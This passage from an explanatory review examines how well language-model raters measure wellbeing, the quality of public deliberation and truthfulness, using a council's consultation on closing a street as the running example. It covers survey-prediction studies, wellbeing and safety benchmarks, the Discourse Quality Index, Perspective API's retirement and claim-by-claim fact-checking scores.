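One explanation is that the models learned mostly from text about rich countries. Errors were indeed larger where incomes and internet use were lower. When the researchers added a sentence to Claude 3.5 Haiku's prompt stating that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to report lower satisfaction, its errors there fell substantially. However, its predictions also changed for Latin America and other regions that the sentence didn't mention.

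Pataranutaporn and colleagues also think the models rely on how similar words are. To test this, they made up circumstances such as listening to unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion. They gave the models fake research papers in which one circumstance raised life satisfaction and the other lowered it. Then they asked the models about people in those two circumstances and in five others, which the papers didn't mention and whose wording fell between the two.

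For GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama, predicted satisfaction changed gradually from one end to the other. The pattern reversed when the papers reversed the two effects, and it did not appear when the papers were about unrelated circumstances. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction, but too weakly to distinguish them from those of models that had not read the papers.

The researchers conclude that the models rely on associations between words instead of understanding the concepts. The experiment is good evidence that the models generalise by similarity, but that isn't always a mistake. Someone who had read only that dinosaur companions make people miserable might reasonably have doubts about a pet pterodactyl. The errors about education and income are better evidence of a problem, because the survey shows the right answers in those cases.

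### Why the estimates are too similar

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) repeated the profile task in September 2026 with six newer models and 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. Within income groups, the standard deviation of people's answers averaged 2.17, compared with 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and between 0.86 and 1.02 for the other five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The models understated the spread by 24% to 60%.

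Some compression is unavoidable in any prediction of this kind. Two people with the same age, income and health can give very different answers, and the best single guess for both is somewhere in between. For predictions that keep squared errors as small as possible:

spread of predictions = correlation with the true answers × spread of the true answers

If the best possible predictions from a profile correlate at 0.6 with people's answers, and the answers have a standard deviation of 2.2, the predictions will have a standard deviation of about 1.3. So even a model that uses the profile perfectly will compress the answers by 40%. A model that compresses them less is adding variation that the profile doesn't support, so Gemini's wider spread doesn't by itself make it the most accurate. Powdthavee found that regressions fitted to the survey also compressed the answers.

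For text, Hong and colleagues suggest replacing each AI score with the average rating given by fans who got that score, so that a 6 becomes a 7.4. This would remove the one-point gap, but the corrected scores would have a standard deviation of only about 2.1, compared with 2.6 for the fans' own ratings.

Compression does little harm if someone only wants an average, but it can hide most of the people who are struggling. Suppose satisfaction among a city's residents is normally distributed, with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.2. About 13% of residents would be below 4.5. A model that gets the average right but produces a standard deviation of 1 would put only 0.6% of them below 4.5. A government that used those predictions to plan mental health services would expect about one-twentieth of the actual need.

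More encouragingly, Powdthavee found that the models reproduced much of the pattern in which groups' answers vary most. Poorer people's answers vary more than richer people's. In the lowest of ten income groups, the spread of people's answers was about 45% above the average across groups, and in the seventh group it was 15% below. Claude Sonnet 5's spread in those groups was 58% above and 17% below its own average, which was much smaller. A model that halved every group's spread would still show correctly which groups vary most.

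He then removed income from the profiles of 2,000 people, and Claude's predictions still varied more for the poorer ones. When he changed only the stated income, Claude predicted higher satisfaction for higher incomes, but the spread of its predictions did not steadily fall as incomes rose. The greater variation among poorer people therefore seems to come mostly from other details in their profiles, such as education, work and hardship, rather than from the stated income.

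Someone planning a survey could use such predictions to decide which groups need larger samples. The predictions would be a poor guide to how many people in those groups are unhappy, because the models often got that number wrong. The pattern was also less reliable within single countries.

### Choosing between whole lives

A model can predict which life someone would choose, rather than estimate how satisfied she is. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) wrote 28 short life stories covering work, family, friendships, income and death. They varied details such as income and age at death, then showed pairs of stories to about 2,900 Americans and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 made the same choices before the researchers had published any human results, so it could not have learned the answers from their paper.

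Two people agreed on 61% of pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person on about 66% of pairs when it answered immediately (a correlation of 0.33) and about 68% when it reasoned first (0.36). The model therefore predicts a stranger's choice better than another stranger does.

This doesn't mean that the model understands people better than they understand each other. The other stranger was asked what she wanted, not what most people would want, and her choice includes her own tastes and some randomness. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. From this, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people choose at random 30% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 when it answers immediately. They also estimate that, without this randomness, an average of 80% of people would prefer one story and 20%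 the other. A model that always knew the majority's preference would then reach:

correlation = 0.70 × 0.91 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.38

The first two numbers are the shares of people's and the model's choices that are not random. GPT-5.4's actual correlation of 0.33 is close to this limit. The researchers estimate that the model correctly infers the majority's preference for 86% of pairs, or 92% when it reasons first, though with wide margins of error.

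The model's valuations of different kinds of lives were also close to people's. The study converted how much people and the model liked each of the 28 stories into an equivalent difference in income. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, its values rose one for one with people's and explained 84% of the variation in them. Its trade-offs between income and a longer life, and between income and hardship at work, were within 50% of people's. When it reasoned before answering, it predicted choices better but matched people's trade-offs less closely.

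The order of the options can bias an AI's pairwise comparisons. The order of the two stories affected GPT-5.4's immediate answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. Soumik's test of order bias would probably have missed this because it used identical answers.

GPT-5.4 did not predict a person's choices noticeably better when the researchers told it her age, gender and family situation, or even her answers to eight questions about money, work, risk and longevity. It seems able to predict what most Americans would choose, but barely able to predict how a particular American's choices would differ. The life someone would choose may also not be the one she would be most satisfied with, since she might choose a higher income and then hate the job.

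### Grading a chatbot's replies

AI raters also score how well chatbot replies support users' wellbeing. Hilliard and colleagues built the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which puts 1,229 questions to a chatbot. Some of the questions have correct answers. For the others, language models told to act as experts grade the reply on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100.

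The total is a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven scores and takes the seventh root, so one low score reduces the total more than it would in an ordinary average. A chatbot with 20 for faith and 80 for everything else would get 66 instead of 71. Without the faith dimension it would get 80. VanderWeele, whose work supplied the other six dimensions, regards religious community as a path to flourishing rather than a component of it. Hilliard and colleagues, most of whom work for the companies Gloo and Valkyrie Intelligence, added faith partly because of research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. Religious users may well agree with them, but the decision could lower a chatbot's total by 14 points, as in this example.

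Hilliard and colleagues say the benchmark measures how well a model contributes to a person's flourishing, but it grades replies, and a reply that pleases a grader may do nothing for the person who receives it. They justify using AI raters by citing research in which a language model agreed with people about chatbot answers more often than people agreed with each other. That research is evidence about which answers people prefer, but it doesn't test whether the advice improves their lives. A direct test would randomly assign people to different chatbots and ask how they were doing some months later.

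Other tests check only whether a reply is safe. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which builds such tests for mental health, thinks they can reward the wrong replies. CIP's *When Safety Evals Select Against the Best Responses* gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they have been feeling hopeless. A reply that expresses sympathy and gives a crisis line number passes. A reply that asks what they feel hopeless about and when it started, as a good therapist would, also passes, but the longer conversation creates more chances to say something wrong. A developer who trains a chatbot to pass may therefore end up with one that gives the generic reply.

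A reply can also look helpful but miss what is wrong. In one CIP case, a user who has washed their hands twenty times that day asks which soap is best, and many models recommend a soap. In another, a migrant worker in the Gulf says they work sixteen-hour shifts and fear being deported if they seek help. The standard advice to see a therapist could get them deported.

These cases show that a safety check can miss bad replies, but not how often it gives a better reply a lower grade. In the one result CIP reports in figures, models' safety scores rose from 54.5% to 68.8% when the developers' instructions described expert therapeutic practice. Aiming for good therapy made the replies safer by the test's standard, which is evidence against the conflict CIP describes. That conflict may appear only once a chatbot is already very safe, or once someone trains it hard on the safety score.

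CIP wants therapists and other experts to define what a good reply looks like, so that tests can reward it. It admits that any such definition reflects somebody's values. A test built around individual self-fulfilment would favour different advice from one built around duties to family, and clinicians may also disagree about the same reply. Test builders should have several clinicians grade the same replies independently and publish how often they agree, because an AI rater can't be reliably right about replies that experts disagree on.

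### Groups and individuals

Estimates from text are more accurate for groups than for individuals, because many individual errors cancel out. In the baseball study, the average AI score for a day correlated at 0.92 with the average rating. Bonner and colleagues cite a review in which wellbeing predictions from social media correlated at 0.33 with individuals' own reports and at 0.54 for regions.

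Averaging doesn't remove errors that a whole group shares, as in the comparison of the north and south sides. Averaging a thousand predictions for Ethiopia didn't correct a model that overestimated Ethiopians' wellbeing. To compare groups, the council needs some survey answers from each.

Text can still reduce the number of survey answers the council needs. The council could combine a survey with AI scores for a much larger number of residents, using the version of prediction-powered inference that gives poor scores less weight. The number of answers required for the same precision then falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the AI scores and the survey answers. With the baseball fans' correlation of 0.82, about 130 answers would give the same precision as 400 without AI scores. With 0.27, about the best that Bonner and colleagues achieved for happiness, the council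 would still need about 370. The larger saving is mostly unavailable in practice, because the fans wrote their explanations after giving a rating, and anyone who has the rating doesn't need to estimate it.

For an individual, a correlation of 0.27 is nearly useless. If the council used it to guess a resident's satisfaction, the typical error would be less than 4% smaller than if it guessed the average for everyone. Even the far more accurate scores for baseball fans were off by more than a point for a third of them. These results wouldn't justify using AI estimates to decide which residents get support, especially as the profile predictions were least accurate for the people who need it most. If a resident has answered a questionnaire and agrees to share something she wrote, Watson and colleagues' results suggest that the text could make her score somewhat more precise. So far they have shown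 this only for depression, in students from one Chinese province.

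## Scoring deliberation and public discussion

The council first wanted to know whether a month of comments amounted to a thoughtful discussion, which political theorists call deliberation. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes four things that theorists want from it. People should give reasons for their positions (rationality), respond to one another (interactivity), treat each other with respect (civility) and have the same opportunity to take part (equality). They should also be willing to change their minds.

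Word counts can partly measure equality. Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026), in *From DQI to C-DQI*, counted the words spoken in committee meetings of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and found that in one meeting the chair spoke 60.5% of the words. Assessing the other three requirements means reading what people said.

### The Discourse Quality Index

In 2003 the political scientist Marco Steenbergen and three colleagues published the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), a codebook for parliamentary debates. It draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a decision is justified if the people it affects could accept it in a free exchange of reasons. A coder looks for a demand, a proposal about what should or should not happen, and then uses seven categories to code the speech that contains it.

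Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, adapted the codebook to online chat. They replaced the category for participation, which suits parliaments, with one for engagement. Here is how their version would score an invented comment from the consultation:

"Sam's right to worry about deliveries, and the shopkeepers have kept this street alive. But if we close it to cars, frail people like my mother could cross safely. What about weekends only?"

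| Dimension | Codes | This comment |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 ignores what others said, 1 responds | 1 (answers Sam) |
| Level of justification | 0 no reason, 1 incomplete reason or mere illustration, 2 one complete reason, 3 two or more | 2 (closure makes crossing safe) |
| Content of justification | 0 one group's interest, 1 neutral, 2 common good | 2 (helps the worst off) |
| Respect for groups | 0 only negative, 1 neutral, 2 positive | 2 (praises the shopkeepers) |
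| Respect for others' demands | 0 only negative, 1 neutral, 2 positive | 1 (no verdict on Sam's proposal) |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 ignores them, 1 insults them, 2 neutral, 3 values them | 3 (Sam is right to worry) |
| Constructive politics | 0 holds a position, 1 seeks agreement on a different issue, 2 seeks it on this one | 2 (weekends only) |

The total is 13 out of 15, but some of these codes are debatable. Another coder might decide that frail people are one group with an interest, and give the comment a 0 for content. The original DQI has no standard procedure for combining codes, so adding them up is also a choice. In a simple sum, respect for counterarguments can count up to three times as much as engagement.

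The furious resident's comment, "I was nearly killed at that crossing in March, with my daughter in the pram. Close it", scores 4. It gets 1 for justification because her story is an illustration, 1 for each of the three categories where silence counts as neutral, and 0 for the rest. "Close it" alone would score 3. "Close it. Sam's argument is idiotic" would score 5, because insulting an argument scores one point more than ignoring it, and mentioning Sam earns another point for engagement.

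A human coder who followed the rules would reach the same totals, so the AI rater hasn't made an error. The DQI gives points for responding to other people, and the resident's story doesn't respond to anyone, even though it may be the most useful thing the council reads that month.

### From toxicity to constructive qualities

Automated scoring of public discussion once focused mostly on abuse. The best-known tool is Perspective, a free service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of the conversation. Perspective also scores comments for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on people's identity.

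A toxicity score can help a moderator find insults, but a thread without insults can still be worthless. Jigsaw and Simon Fraser University took an early step towards scoring good qualities by collecting 12,000 news comments that people had annotated for positive contributions. In April 2024 Jigsaw added experimental "bridging attributes" to Perspective, which were meant to pick out comments that add to a conversation, according to Hi-Network's *Google's Jigsaw subsidiary adds AI tools to build a nicer internet* (2024). The seven attributes included nuance, reasoning, curiosity and compassion. Ben's Bites' *Google's Jigsaw expands Perspective API* links to *TIME*'s report on the launch.

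Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to rerun a study that relied on Perspective's scores.

Researchers had trouble repeating such studies even while the service was running. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or examined it. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a log of changes or letting users stay on an old version. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts for testing language models, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

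Perspective's definition of toxicity was also inconsistent. Jigsaw told users that a toxic comment is both rude and likely to drive people away, but annotators could apply the label if either was true. It is also doubtful that rude comments drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there. Many researchers then used the toxicity score to measure other things, such as political incivility. On tweets by members of Congress, no cut-off for the score gave an F1 above 0.33 against human codes for incivility.

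An AI rater with a rubric avoids some of this, because the council can write its own definition and supply the thread as context. But if a company owns the model, the company can still change or withdraw it. The council should keep its human-rated comments so that it can test any replacement against them.

### Using scores to improve a platform

Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, used AI scores to judge a feature of Stanford's online deliberation platform. Groups of typically 5 to 12 people meet there by video, while software manages the agenda and the queue of speakers. GPT-4 read the transcripts and rated contributions from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

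- whether the contribution supports its point with examples or anecdotes
- whether it introduces new ideas, perspectives or solutions
- whether it builds on earlier statements and the proposal
- whether it raises points likely to improve the discussion that follows.

The researchers call the first criterion justification. The DQI uses the same word, but an illustration alone scores only 1 out of 3 under the DQI, so the story of the near miss could get top marks under the researchers' scheme and low marks under the DQI.

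To check GPT-4's ratings, eight research assistants rated 30 contributions from an American event on climate change and voting systems. The researchers compared GPT-4 with one, two or three assistants at a time, treating the average rating of the remaining assistants as correct. GPT-4 was closer to that average than single assistants were on all four criteria, and closer than pairs on all but justification. Groups of three were closer than GPT-4 on all four. The assistants agreed with each other only weakly or moderately, so GPT-4 may have done better than individuals partly because its ratings were less noisy.

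GPT-4 also systematically scored contributions 0.64 points lower than people did on justification and 0.31 points higher on improving the discussion. Constant errors like these cancel out in comparisons between two groups of contributions.

The platform shows a pop-up to people who haven't spoken for three minutes, encouraging them to contribute. For research, it randomly skips some of these nudges. People asked to speak within 30 seconds after 10.5% of the 27,899 nudges shown, compared with 6.4% of the 5,222 skipped. The designers worried that nudged people would talk without having much to say, but contributions after a nudge scored 0.03 to 0.07 points higher than those after a skipped one. When the researchers compared people's nudged contributions with their own other contributions, the differences were close to zero.

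This is a sensible use of AI scores because the nudges were random, the question was about averages, and rating a 45-minute session cost less than $4. The result supports the claim that nudges bring in more contributions of about the same quality on these four criteria. It doesn't show whether the additional contributions helped anyone form a better opinion. Gelauff and colleagues left the link between quality scores and changes of opinion for later research.

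### An experiment with an AI score as its main result

Li and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can prepare people for a discussion. They put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three. Each group spent ten minutes in a text chat discussing one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid, live facial recognition by police, or ending federal money for public broadcasting. Before the discussion, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think. Others answered much the same questions in writing on their own, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

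The main outcome was the DQI score, averaged over a group's messages. Groups prepared by the chatbot scored 0.23 points higher than the control groups and 0.19 points higher than groups whose members had reflected alone in writing. Solitary writing made no detectable difference compared with the control. The 0.23-point gap is 0.31 standard deviations, which puts about 62% of the chatbot groups above the median control group. The same gap would also result if one message in nine went from giving no reason to giving a complete one. The chatbot helped only groups whose members disagreed at the start.

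Gemma 4 31B, the model that scored the messages, had also chatted with the participants. People who have just talked to Gemma for seven minutes may pick up its phrasing, and Gemma may then score that phrasing more highly. Li and colleagues rescored every message with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the two models' group averages correlated at 0.88. This suggests that random error is not a major problem, but both models come from Google and may score the same phrasing highly.

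The human check is more informative. Three people rated each of 108 messages, spread across topics, conditions and levels of quality. They agreed with Gemma on whether a message was relevant 93.5% of the time. For the 89 messages that both considered relevant, the correlations were:

| Dimension | Gemma and people | Gemma and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Constructive politics | 0.63 | 0.77 |
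| Respect for demands | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Engagement | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Content of justification | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Respect for groups | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.77 |

(The last column covers nearly 8,000 messages.)

The total score is reasonably reliable, but the score for respect for groups is not. Gemma and the human raters gave the same code for 73% of messages, mostly because nearly every message is neutral about groups. They hardly agreed on which messages were not neutral. Li and colleagues name respect for groups as one of three dimensions behind the improvement in groups that disagreed, but the human ratings provide little support for that part of the result.

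A sample of 108 messages is also too small to show whether Gemma favoured people it had coached. Its total was within one point of the human total for only 48% of messages, which suggests errors with a standard deviation of about 2 points. With about 30 relevant messages per condition, the difference in average error between two conditions has a standard error of √(2²/30 + 2²/30), or about 0.5 points. The effect is only 0.23, so this check would probably miss Gemma's bias even if it accounted for the whole effect. Several thousand human ratings, or a rater from another company, would make the finding much more convincing.

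### Codebooks written by models

Shizgal and colleagues had models write the codebook too, because they suspected that a scheme based on theory would fit some parliaments badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one codebook from academic papers on deliberation and others from ten transcripts of Knesset committees. A further version combined both kinds of material. Six models then applied each codebook, along with the original DQI, to 100 other transcripts.

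The researchers judged the codebooks mainly by how well the six models agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The codebooks based on transcripts scored 0.57 to 0.58, the one based on papers 0.49, the combined one 0.46 and the DQI 0.40.

This is weak evidence that the new codebooks are better, because agreement depends on which categories a codebook contains. The models agreed closely about procedural decorum (0.83) and about respect and civility (0.79), but alpha was only 0.08 for the DQI's level of justification, which is central to deliberation. If the DQI's 0.40 is the plain average of its seven categories, deleting justification would raise it to (7 × 0.40 − 0.08) ÷ 6, or about 0.45. Someone who picks codebooks by agreement will therefore tend to measure decorum rather than how well people justify their positions.

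Shizgal and colleagues argue that models from different organisations have different biases, so agreement among them is stronger evidence. But models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

The researchers recognise that agreement doesn't establish validity, and they compared the codebooks with a separate measure of quality, but that measure is itself an AI score. GPT-6 Luna read three turns at a time and marked each exchange as good or bad deliberation. It matched human experts on 82% of 50 test exchanges, but these were the easier cases, because the researchers had discarded exchanges on which the experts disagreed.

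All six codebooks had correlations with it of 0.59 to 0.66. The codebook with the highest agreement among models, written from transcripts in response to a Hebrew prompt, tied with the DQI for the lowest correlation. The differences are probably too small to rank the codebooks, but there is no sign that more agreement brings more validity. A council could still have a model propose categories from the council's own threads, then let residents and experts decide which matter.

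### How people talk and whether they reason together

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) argues that even if AI raters gave exactly the same DQI codes as experts, this would not be enough, because the scores capture how participants talk and not whether they reason together. People can give reasons, thank each other and propose compromises without influencing each other's thinking.

Flechtner's alternative is the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. It ignores the transcript. Before and after the discussion, participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a few policies. For each pair of people, one correlation shows how similar their considerations are, and another how similar their policy rankings are. If the group shares an understanding of the issue, the two should match. People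 who see the issue alike should want similar policies, and people who see it differently should want different ones. The index is:

DRI = 1 − 2 × average gap between the two correlations

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla discuss the street. Their considerations stay the same, but Ben learns that his favourite option would block ambulances and ranks the policies again.

| Pair | Similarity of considerations | Similarity of rankings before | Similarity of rankings after |
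|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ana and Carla | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Ben and Carla | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

Before the discussion the gaps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. They average 0.4, so the DRI is 0.2. Afterwards the last gap falls to 0.1, so the average is 0.17 and the DRI is 0.67. Ben and Carla now disagree about what to do, which would lower a measure of consensus, but the DRI rises because their disagreement follows from their different views of the issue.

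Flechtner applied both kinds of measure to groups of five language models, which discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. On AQuA, an automated measure related to the DQI and scored from 0 to 4, the models averaged 2.94, while people in a European deliberative poll averaged 2.98. But even when instructions stated the norms of deliberation, the models' DRI rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for people in the assemblies. The models also started with about a third of the diversity of views found among people, so they had few differences to reconcile.

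The contrast shows only that language models can be polite without reasoning together much. Politeness and joint reasoning may go together more often in people. The human figures for AQuA come from one event and those for the DRI from twelve others, so they don't show whether the human groups that talked best also reasoned best. The DRI also doesn't measure whether beliefs are true, so a group that reasons consistently from a false belief can score 1.

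Flechtner cites Knobloch and Gastil (2022) and Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2016) to support the claim that respectful and well-run deliberations can fail to improve people's understanding. Li and colleagues cite research on citizens' juries in which jurors' attitudes changed more while they gathered information and reflected than during the formal discussion, so a score based on the discussion would miss most of the change.

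Li and colleagues' own experiment gives a partial example. The chatbot groups had higher DQI scores, but their members' opinions moved by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale from start to finish, compared with 0.79 in the control groups. People who had just talked to the chatbot rated their understanding of their opponents' reasons higher than the control group rated theirs. By the end of the discussion that difference was no longer significant, perhaps because the control group had learned the same things from the discussion. So the discussions with higher DQI scores didn't clearly leave people with a better understanding than the control discussions did.

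One reply is that good process has value in itself. A shopkeeper who loses the vote is owed reasons and a respectful hearing, whether or not anyone learns from the exchange. People also notice good process. Behrendt and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI assistant suggested more considerate wording to people chatting about gun control. The suggestions improved the conversations and made people feel better understood.

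This reply is right about the value of process, and Flechtner partly accepts it by treating process as one of three requirements, alongside shared reasoning and diversity. But it limits what the council can claim. With a valid DQI score, the council could report that residents gave reasons and treated each other decently, but not that the consultation helped them think the problem through. People could easily read a score named "reasoning" as support for the second claim, even if it had only been tested against the first.

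### Other languages, dialects, sarcasm and anger

Even as measures of how people talk, the scores can be unfair to some speakers. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* reported on research that found correlations between dialect and Perspective's toxicity scores, a sign of possible racial bias. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective also gave high scores to slurs that a group had reclaimed and to comments that objected to hate speech. An early version rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic.

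A language model that reads the whole thread may do better on all of these, but the council should test it. Speakers of a dialect could write pairs of comments that make the same point, one in the dialect and one in standard English, and any consistent difference in their scores would be bias. For other languages, people who speak them should rate the original comments, because a translation can lose politeness or add rudeness. A rubric written for one language may also not suit another. When Shizgal and colleagues gave Gemini the same transcripts with a prompt in English and then in Hebrew, it wrote two different codebooks. The researchers, who are native Hebrew speakers, merged and corrected them.

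Sarcasm can lead a rater to give a high code where a low one is correct. "Brilliant point about deliveries, Sam, because nobody has ever invented the trolley" is an insult, so its code for counterarguments should be 1. A rater that takes it literally would see praise and give it a 3. The DQI gives praise priority over criticism, so the second half of the sentence would not lower the code.

Short questions tend to go unscored. The DQI leaves clarifying questions out of the score, and Gelauff and colleagues removed contributions of under 100 characters. Neither method would score "Have you asked the bus company?", although that question might change the whole discussion.

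Anger is harder to score because people disagree about whether it should count against a comment. The DQI has no code for it, and the resident with the pram lost points only for what she left out. But two of the codebooks that models wrote from Knesset transcripts included a category for emotional regulation, and the six models hardly agreed on it (alphas of 0.15 and 0.19). Someone who nearly lost her child has good reason not to sound calm. If the council rewards composure, it will favour residents for whom the road is a minor inconvenience. It could instead code anger separately from insults and leave anger out of the total, or publish the scores with and without anger.

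### Outcomes that could check the scores

The council could test its scores against how the discussion affected participants, and the easiest way to find out is to ask them. Li and colleagues' final survey asked whether participants had felt heard and respected, and whether they had learned something new. The question about feeling heard and respected is a good check on the respect codes, because a polite message can still feel dismissive to its recipient.

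People's answers about how much they learned are less reliable. In the same experiment, people who reflected alone in writing rated their understanding of the policy 0.20 standard deviations lower than the control group did. Li and colleagues attribute this to people discovering how little they know when they try to explain how a policy works. If so, a lower self-rating can be a sign of progress.

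A short quiz before and after the discussion would avoid this problem. Questions could cover how many parking spaces the street has, or which bus routes would have to move. Residents could also state the best argument against their own view, and people who hold the opposing view could judge the answer.

Changes of opinion are easy to measure but hard to interpret. A participant may change her mind because she heard a good argument or because others in her group seemed sure of themselves. Another may learn a great deal and keep her position for better reasons. Opinions converged somewhat more in the chatbot groups than in the control groups during the discussion, which could reflect understanding or conformity. The DRI helps with this problem because it measures whether people's preferences fit their reasons and doesn't count agreement as a success.

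The quality of the decision matters most to the council, but it is the hardest to use as a check, because there is only one decision to judge per street and a well-argued decision can still turn out badly. The council could record residents' predictions, such as how much trade the shops would lose, and compare them with the takings a year later. That would test the factual part of the discussion but not how well the group weighed the shopkeepers' income against the safety of people crossing the road.

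To find out whether people learn more in high-scoring discussions, the council would need many separate groups. If the true correlation between a group's DQI score and its improvement on the quiz were 0.3, the council would need about 85 groups, or 425 residents at five per group, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Groups with better-educated members might both talk better and learn more, so a correlation alone wouldn't show that good discussion causes learning. The council could randomly give half the groups preparation, as Li and colleagues did, and see whether quiz results rise along with DQI scores.

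## Scoring truthfulness

The council must wait a year to check residents' predictions about trade, but it can check many of their other claims straight away. Truthfulness therefore looks easier to score than wellbeing or deliberation, though how easy depends on what the score is supposed to mean.

Suppose a resident writes, "The last number 9 bus leaves at seven, so anyone on a late shift will be stranded." She believes this, but the timetable has changed and the last bus now leaves at eleven. A shopkeeper who writes the same sentence after seeing the new timetable is lying. A rater who sees only the text cannot tell the lie from the honest mistake.

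Another resident writes that the shops' takings "will definitely" fall by a third, and his only evidence is one bad Saturday. He may be right, but he is far more confident than his evidence justifies. A fourth comment reads, "The council tried a car-free weekend in March. The bakery and the shoe shop have both closed since." Both sentences are true, but the shops had announced in January that they would close, so the comment gives the false impression that the car-free weekend caused the closures.

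Truthfulness can therefore mean that a claim is true, that its author believes it, that the author's confidence fits the evidence, or that the text as a whole doesn't mislead. The rubric has to specify which. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of deception by language models, counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, even if it misleads by selective emphasis or omission. By that rule, the comment about the bakery would count as truthful. The rule is reasonable for a study of lying, but a council worried about misleading comments would need one that counts them as untruthful.

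To judge whether someone believes a claim, a rater needs evidence from outside the comment, such as an earlier message in which the shopkeeper thanks the bus company for the later service. Confidence is easier to check across many claims. If a chatbot says it is 80% sure of each of 50 answers, about 40 should be right. If only 30 are, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to answer questions and then state how likely each answer was to be correct. They measured how well this stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.61 for questions with a single right answer and 0.26 for questions with several, such as naming one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. Some models may have lowered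 their confidence because another answer would also have been correct.

Vague questions had the opposite effect on several other measures of confidence, which came out too high. Three of the five models never asked for clarification when given a question like "When was that building constructed?" They had been told to give only a short answer, which may have discouraged them from asking.

### When the right answer is known

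AI raters are most reliable when they have a reference answer. Goloburda and colleagues used GPT-5 to mark the models' answers, then had a person mark a sample. GPT-5's marks matched the person's on 98.0% of answers to questions with one right answer and 99.3% of answers to questions with several. For vague questions, where GPT-5 only had to classify whether the model had asked for clarification, the marks matched on 100% of answers.

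These figures are based on short answers and one human annotator's judgments. They also don't show that GPT-5 can recall the facts, because its prompt included the correct answers for the first two types of question. It had to recognize that "Robert Zimmerman" and "Bob Dylan" are the same person, which a program that compares spellings would miss. This method is close to a conventional metric, but uses a language model to allow for differences in wording.

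Marking isn't always this easy, even with a reference answer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to mark answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions. When a different model marked the same answers, up to a third of the labels changed.

### Checking a text claim by claim

Most texts don't come with reference answers. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot how closing the street would affect the buses, and the council wants to score its reply. The usual method has four steps:

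1. A language model splits the reply into claims that can be checked separately. "The number 9, which runs every ten minutes, would move to Park Road" contains two claims, one about the timetable and one about the route. "The street would be nicer" is an opinion, so the model leaves it out.
2. A search engine looks for evidence on each claim. VeriScore, the system Amatya and colleagues used, retrieves ten web results per claim.
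3. A language model compares each claim with the evidence and labels it. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) uses the labels "supported", "contradicted" and "unverifiable". VeriScore's scores only distinguish supported claims from the rest.
4. A formula combines the labels into a score, usually the share of claims that are supported, called precision.

If the reply makes ten claims and the evidence supports eight, its precision is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. Another chatbot replies only that the number 9 is a bus and that it uses the street. The evidence supports both claims, so this reply gets a perfect 1.0 even though it is useless.

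A measure of coverage, called recall, can correct this. VeriScore divides the number of supported claims by K, the number it expects in a full answer, and caps the result at 1. It then combines precision and recall into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With K set to 10, the order changes:

| Reply | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
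| Full | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Evasive | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

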